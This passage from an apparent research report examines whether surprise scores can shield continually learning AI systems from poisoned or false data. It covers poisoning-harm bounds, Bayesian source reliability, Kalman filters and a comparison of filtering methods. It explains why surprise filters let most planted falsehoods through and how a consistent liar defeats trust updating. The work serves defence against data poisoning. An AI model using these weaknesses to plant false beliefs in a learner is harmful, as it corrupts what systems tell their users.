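The attacker can make the memory swing up and down but can't push its average higher, however they time the false readings. Without the cap, a steady supply of false readings of 1,002 would raise the average to 52.

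For other models, Bose and colleagues prove that the average harm is never more than

max over θ and z of [ harm(θ) + expected λ after the update − λ(θ) ]

where θ stands for the model's current parameters, z for the poisoned example and λ for any suitable function of the parameters. The proof relies on the fact that, once the learning process has settled into a steady pattern, the rises and falls in λ cancel out on average. The average harm therefore equals the average of the whole expression in brackets, and an average can't exceed the maximum. The difficult part is finding a λ that makes this maximum small enough to be useful.

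Bose and colleagues found workable limits for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. They tested the classifiers on pairs of image categories and on ratings of how helpful and correct language models' answers were, with 1 to 5% of the data poisoned. In the image tests, none of the attacks they tried did more harm than the calculated limit. They also used the limits to choose safer settings, such as the step size. For the ratings, a fixed language model turned each answer into features, and they trained only a linear reward model on those features. They leave limits for deep networks, which include today's language models, to future work.

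The guarantee also depends on what counts as harm. In the image tests, harm meant error on ordinary data, and a model can score well on that measure while giving one wrong thesis deadline. The framework allows a narrower target, but someone has to choose it beforehand. The value of ε also has to be right. If an attacker opens enough new accounts to raise the share of poisoned examples above 5%, a limit calculated for 5% no longer applies.

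## Why a surprise score cannot tell whether to trust a source

The methods for judging people all needed information from outside the message, such as the sender's earlier answers or the chain of sources behind a claim. Bayes' theorem explains why, because it separates how improbable a claim is from how much a particular source's report should count as evidence for it. A surprise score measures only the improbability.

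### Belief in a report

Let H be the claim that the thesis deadline has moved to 15 March, and P(H) the probability the university assistant gives it beforehand. A source then reports the new date, and R stands for this report. What the assistant should now believe depends on how often the source would make the report if the claim were true, P(R | H), and how often if it were false, P(R | not H):

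P(H | R) = P(R | H) · P(H) / [ P(R | H) · P(H) + P(R | not H) · P(not H) ]

Dividing this by the matching formula for "not H" removes the denominator and leaves a relation between odds:

P(H | R) / P(not H | R) = [ P(H) / P(not H) ] × [ P(R | H) / P(R | not H) ]

The last ratio is the source's trustworthiness. Statisticians call it the likelihood ratio, and *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) describes it as a natural measure of the quality of evidence. If the ratio is 1, the report carries no information, because the source is equally likely to make it whether the claim is true or false. The surprise at the claim, −log P(H), is the same whoever reports it.

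Suppose the assistant gives the new date a probability of 1%, a surprise of 4.6 nats, and three different sources report it.

| Source | Reports it if true | Reports it if false | Surprise at the claim | Trustworthiness | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar's newsletter | 95% | 0.1% | 4.6 nats | 950 | 91% |
| Student rumour | 95% | 50% | 4.6 nats | 1.9 | 2% |
| Prankster | 5% | 50% | 4.6 nats | 0.1 | 0.1% |

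A filter that accepts surprising claims would learn the date from all three sources, and an outlier screen would reject it from all three.

We can use a surprise score to calculate how trustworthy a source must be to make a claim more likely than not, but not whether the source is that trustworthy. For a claim H with a surprise of s, the source's trustworthiness must exceed P(not H) / P(H), which equals eˢ − 1. This threshold is 1.7 at 1 nat, 99 at 4.6 nats and about 1,000 at 6.9 nats.

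The assistant also can't tell whether to trust a source by predicting who will say what and measuring its surprise at the report instead of the claim. The newsletter makes the report with probability 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99, or about 0.0105, which is a surprise of 4.56 nats. For the rumour it is 0.68 nats, so the better source is now the more surprising one. But a source that announced the date 1.05% of the time, whether or not it was true, would also score 4.56 nats, and its report shouldn't change the assistant's belief about the date.

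Bayesian surprise does separate the first two sources, at 3.9 nats for the newsletter and 0.003 for the rumour, but only because the calculation starts from each source's two rates. If the assistant mistook the prankster for the registrar, the false date would also score 3.9 nats.

A language model assigns probabilities to words, but the argument above treats those probabilities as beliefs about the world. A true date in odd phrasing can have higher surprisal than a false one in a familiar sentence, so surprisal is only a rough guide even to P(H).

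### Error and weight in the Kalman filter

The same division appears in the Kalman filter, a method for combining a prediction with an imperfect measurement. It dates from 1960, and the Apollo guidance computer used it. Austin, in *The Kalman Filter. Helping Chickens Cross the Road*, derives it from two bell curves. One describes the current estimate m, with variance w, and the other describes a new measurement o, from an instrument whose noise has variance s. Multiplying the curves gives a narrower one that lies between them:

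error = o − m

weight = w / (w + s)

new m = m + weight · error

new w = (1 − weight) · w

The error is surprise in the sense of prediction error, and the weight is how much to trust the measurement relative to the estimate. The formula for the weight doesn't include the measurement, so errors of 1 and 100 from the same instrument get the same weight.

Suppose the estimate is 2, its variance is 4, and a reading of 12 arrives. The error is 10 whatever the noise variance. If the noise variance is 1, the weight is 4/5, or 0.8, and the estimate moves to 10. If the noise variance is 36, the weight is 4/40, or 0.1, and the estimate moves to 3. The one-number memory in the section on Titans also moved from 2 to 3 on a reading of 12, because its step size amounted to a weight of 0.1. That weight suits the noisy instrument but is much too small for the accurate one.

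With each reading w shrinks, so the filter gives later readings less and less weight. Austin shows such a filter lagging behind a moving object, and corrects this by adding some variance at every step. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, call this added variance volatility, v, because it represents how much the true value changes between observations:

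weight = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

If w and s are both 4 and v is 0, the weight on a new reading is 0.5. Raising v to 12 raises the weight to 0.8, while raising s to 16 lowers it to 0.2. Both changes raise the average squared error from 8 to 20, so the data become equally surprising, but the learner should rely on new readings more in the first case and less in the second.

Piray and Daw's model can distinguish real change from noise over a long series of observations, because readings stay near the new level after a real change, whereas noise scatters them. Without the part that estimates noise, the model treats noise as change. Piray and Daw suggest that something similar happens in anxiety disorders.

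Comparing a surprising reading with later ones doesn't help with a single surprising message, which has no later readings. The filter also assumes that errors scatter around the truth. A source that keeps repeating the same false date violates that assumption and produces the same steady pattern as a real change.

### What an improbable report reveals about its source

The best reply to this argument is that surprise also carries some information about the source, because someone who reports a very improbable event is more likely to be wrong, other things being equal.

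Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model this by assuming that a source is either fully reliable and always correct, or fully unreliable and no better than a random device. An unreliable source makes the report with some fixed probability a, whatever the truth. If r is the initial probability that the source is reliable, then after the report, as Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out,

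P(reliable | R) = r · P(H) / [ r · P(H) + (1 − r) · a ]

In this example, a source has a 50% chance of being reliable (r = 0.5) and makes a claim with a probability of 1%. If an unreliable source would make this report half of the time (a = 0.5), trust in the source falls from 50% to 2%, while belief in the claim rises from 1% to 2.9%. If an unreliable source would instead pick one of 100 dates at random (a = 0.01), trust stays at 50% and belief rises to 50.5%. The surprise is 4.6 nats in both cases. Trust falls when the claim is less probable than an unreliable source's chance of making it, and a surprise score doesn't measure that chance.

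In *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, McGrew (2025) gives the example of a fair lottery. If there are a million tickets, the winning number has a surprise of 13.8 nats, yet a witness who reports it loses no credibility, because the number was improbable only in being specific. Any particular date for a thesis deadline is also improbable. However, students who want more time are more likely to report a later deadline than an earlier one, so a later date should reduce our trust in them more.

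A series of improbable claims damages a source's credibility more than a single one does. The philosopher Robert Fogelin imagined a man named Henry who tells story after story about meeting celebrities, and argued that low probability alone can make testimony unbelievable. McGrew, in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, replies that Henry loses credibility because he tells several stories about independent events. This suggests that a filter should keep a record of surprise for each user, not just each message. It would still have to allow for common causes. If the semester starts two weeks late, the deadlines for theses, exams and fees all move together, and a student who correctly reports all three changes will seem as unreliable as Henry.

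### Agreement between independent sources

McGrew's 2025 paper also shows that a second, independent witness can "give back" credibility that the first one lost. In the example with 100 dates, a second student who independently reports 15 March raises belief in the date from 50.5% to 99%, and trust in the first student from 50% to 98%, because two people picking dates at random would rarely pick the same one. But if unreliable students report 15 March half of the time, two of them will often agree. Two reports then raise belief in the date only to 8%, and trust in the first student from 2% to 6%.

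A filter could use this. Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest keeping unsourced claims in an erasable memory until they are independently confirmed. They take the standard of proof from hadith scholarship, where a *mutawatir* report is one with so many independent chains of transmission that collusion is implausible. The idea depends on knowing which chains are independent. If the second student copied the date from the first, belief should stay at 50.5%, although the claim is exactly as surprising as before.

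Bovens and Hartmann also compared hearing a claim twice from one source with hearing it once from each of two. Two sources raise belief in the claim more only if (1 − a)(1 − r) is below one half. With r = 0.3 and a = 0.1, one source that repeats itself raises belief in a 1% claim to 31%, while two sources raise it to 22%. An unreliable source in their model answers at random each time, so one that gives the same answer twice is probably reliable. The result depends on this assumption. A user who believes a rumour, or who is paid to spread it, will repeat it every time, so the repetition adds no evidence that the rumour is true.

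The same model also produces the opposite effect. Suppose an instrument of doubtful reliability tests two different predictions of a theory and both readings are positive. If the predictions are weak tests, the second reading can lower belief in the theory, because an instrument that confirms everything is probably giving random readings. Users who approve every answer deserve similar suspicion, even though nothing they approve is surprising.

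### Judging sources by one's own beliefs

To use any of these formulas, a system must estimate how reliable the source is. Hahn and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. The first compares the source's earlier reports with what turned out to be true, as the makers of a pregnancy test do when they count its true and false positives. This doesn't work for one-off events or for sources without a record. The second judges a source by how well its reports fit what one already believes. By this method, someone who hears that the Earth is flat should find the claim very slightly more probable and trust the speaker less. Experiments suggest that people reason like this, and some philosophers have defended it as rational.

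The second method needs only the learner's own predictions, which makes it attractive for a system that learns from a stream of data. The bank's trust score used this method when it compared employees with the classifier they were correcting. The judges did much the same when they rejected updates for contradicting what they had learned, even when given a source.

The danger is that a wrong belief lowers trust in the sources that could correct it. Hahn and colleagues study this with a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson. It assigns a probability to every possible reliability x, from 0 for a source that is always wrong to 1 for one that is always right. If t is the average reliability and P the current belief, then after a report in favour of the claim

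new P = t · P / [ t · P + (1 − t)(1 − P) ]

and the probability of each x is multiplied by x · P + (1 − x)(1 − P) and rescaled. A source that agrees with the current belief thus gains trust, and one that disagrees loses it.

Suppose the thesis deadline has moved, and the registrar announces it three times to an assistant that gives the new date a probability of 1%. The assistant's trust in the registrar starts at an average of 67%, with higher reliabilities more probable than lower ones, as in most of these simulations. The last column shows the belief that results from considering all the announcements together.

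| Announcements | Belief in the new date | Trust in the registrar | Belief from all announcements together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 67% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 41% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 34% | 3.9% |

After the second announcement, the model's estimate of the registrar's accuracy is below 50%, so the third announcement lowers the probability it assigns to the new date. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) identify this mechanism in simulations where evidence against a belief can end up supporting it.

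According to Merdes and colleagues, the step-by-step calculation goes wrong because it updates belief and trust separately. After a report, the two are linked, since the registrar is more likely to be reliable if the date is right, and separate updates lose this link. Considering all the reports together preserves it, but the system must then store every report and recalculate from the start. A model that writes claims into its weights and doesn't keep the reports can't do this. Even with the full calculation, belief rises slowly when every report comes from the same source. The registrar would have to make 98 announcements to bring the belief to 50%, because repetition alone does little to show that a source is reliable.

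Adjusting trust in this way also helped little in simulations. Merdes and colleagues gave agents ten reports from one source, with no prior knowledge of whether the claim was true. Agents that adjusted their trust were about as accurate as agents that assumed throughout that the source was right two thirds of the time. None of the agents did well when the source was usually wrong, because a consistent liar's reports agree with each other just as an honest source's do. Telling the agents how often such claims are true improved their estimates of trust much more than their accuracy.

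Hahn and colleagues then connected 30 to 90 agents in a network, where they received evidence from the world and could tell their neighbours what they believed. Without communication, agents with fixed trust never split into camps with opposite, extreme beliefs, while agents that judged evidence by their own beliefs sometimes did. Communication made these splits more common, especially in larger networks. The agents had no motive to prefer one answer, so the splits came from how they processed evidence. Von Sydow and colleagues found that when agents communicated, those that adjusted their trust approached the truth faster at first. When the evidence was right only 66% of the time, agents with fixed trust later overtook them, because some groups that adjusted their trust stayed divided or settled near the wrong answer.

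Knowing the outcomes can break this loop. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants initially showed a partisan bias in how they used information. With external feedback, they overcame it and learned to trust credible sources regardless of party. The university assistant could similarly record who reported each change and later check what the university had decided. For judges, Metales and Grabenheinrich recommend measuring separately what share of true claims and what share of false claims a judge accepts. These are the two rates in Bayes' theorem, with the judge as the source, and measuring them requires claims that someone already knows to be true or false.

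Hahn and colleagues note that a learner can noticeably misjudge the quality of its evidence and still reach the truth, provided it has plenty of independent evidence and is right about whether each piece supports or counts against a claim. An attacker would try to undermine both conditions.

### How the cases compare

The table compares the main methods from the report's earlier cases. For each method, it lists the largest model whose size the studies give, or the kind of test if they give no size.

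| Method | What the score detects | Largest test | False or hostile data | Use outside experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity rewards | Observations that are badly predicted, rare or becoming predictable | Video games and simulated mazes | Random noise | None reported |
| RHO-LOSS | Examples a holdout model predicts better than the current model | Over a million web photographs | Wrong labels | None reported |
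| Perplexity limits | Text that a model finds improbable | 8 billion parameters | Planted text, some of it very fluent | Preparing training data |
| Titans and MIRAS | Text that the memory reconstructs badly | 1.3 billion parameters | None | None reported |
| SuRe | Sequences that the model finds improbable | 8 billion parameters | None | None reported |
| Novelty detectors | Inputs unlike stored classes or examples | Image, speech and chat prototypes | No deliberately false answers | None reported |
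| Autolearn | Unfamiliar passages, then conflicts with the model's own knowledge | 27 billion parameters | 20 false passages | None reported |
| Claim stream with added checks | New claims, then contradictions, a judge's verdict and matching sources | 3 billion parameters | Up to half lies, and planted sources | None reported |
| Filtering by user | People whose labels or ratings often contradict predictions | A public chatbot | Simulated and real trolls | Tried on BlenderBot 3x's training data |
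| User ratings as reward | Answers that people like | GPT-4o | Uncontrolled | Yes |

The methods are immature mainly because their good results rarely come from tests with deliberately corrupted data. Titans and SuRe did well on data that nobody had tried to corrupt. When researchers added falsehoods to the data stream, surprise filters let most of them through. Comparing new claims with the original model's beliefs kept out most falsehoods about known facts, but it held back true updates about as often. Telling the two apart required evidence from outside the learner. Perplexity limits have the most practical use, but developers set the threshold and can inspect the data before training, which makes filtering much easier than it is for an assistant that learns from whoever talks to it.

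Most of the tests were also small. For example, Metales and Grabenheinrich ran their student models on a single laptop. Larger models may change the figures, but the Bayesian argument doesn't depend on model size, because no amount of prior knowledge about thesis deadlines shows how often a particular student makes things up.

Results about surprise are also hard to combine because researchers use the word for different quantities, and a finding about one may not hold for the others. In *SuRe*, for example, Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) call their score Bayesian surprise, although it doesn't measure a change in belief.

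*A Cognitive Lens on Selective Memory in Neural Sequence Models* lists two gaps in these designs besides the lack of replay. First, the memories don't correct for their own selection. If a memory records surprising events ten times as strongly as ordinary ones, the system should count each surprising event a tenth as much when it estimates how common such events are. Second, the memories lack reconsolidation, the process in which recalling a human memory opens it to revision. This gap matters more for trust, because a source's reliability often becomes clear only after the system has learned from it. By then, a claim from that source may be in the model's weights, where it is hard to remove without affecting other things the model has learned.
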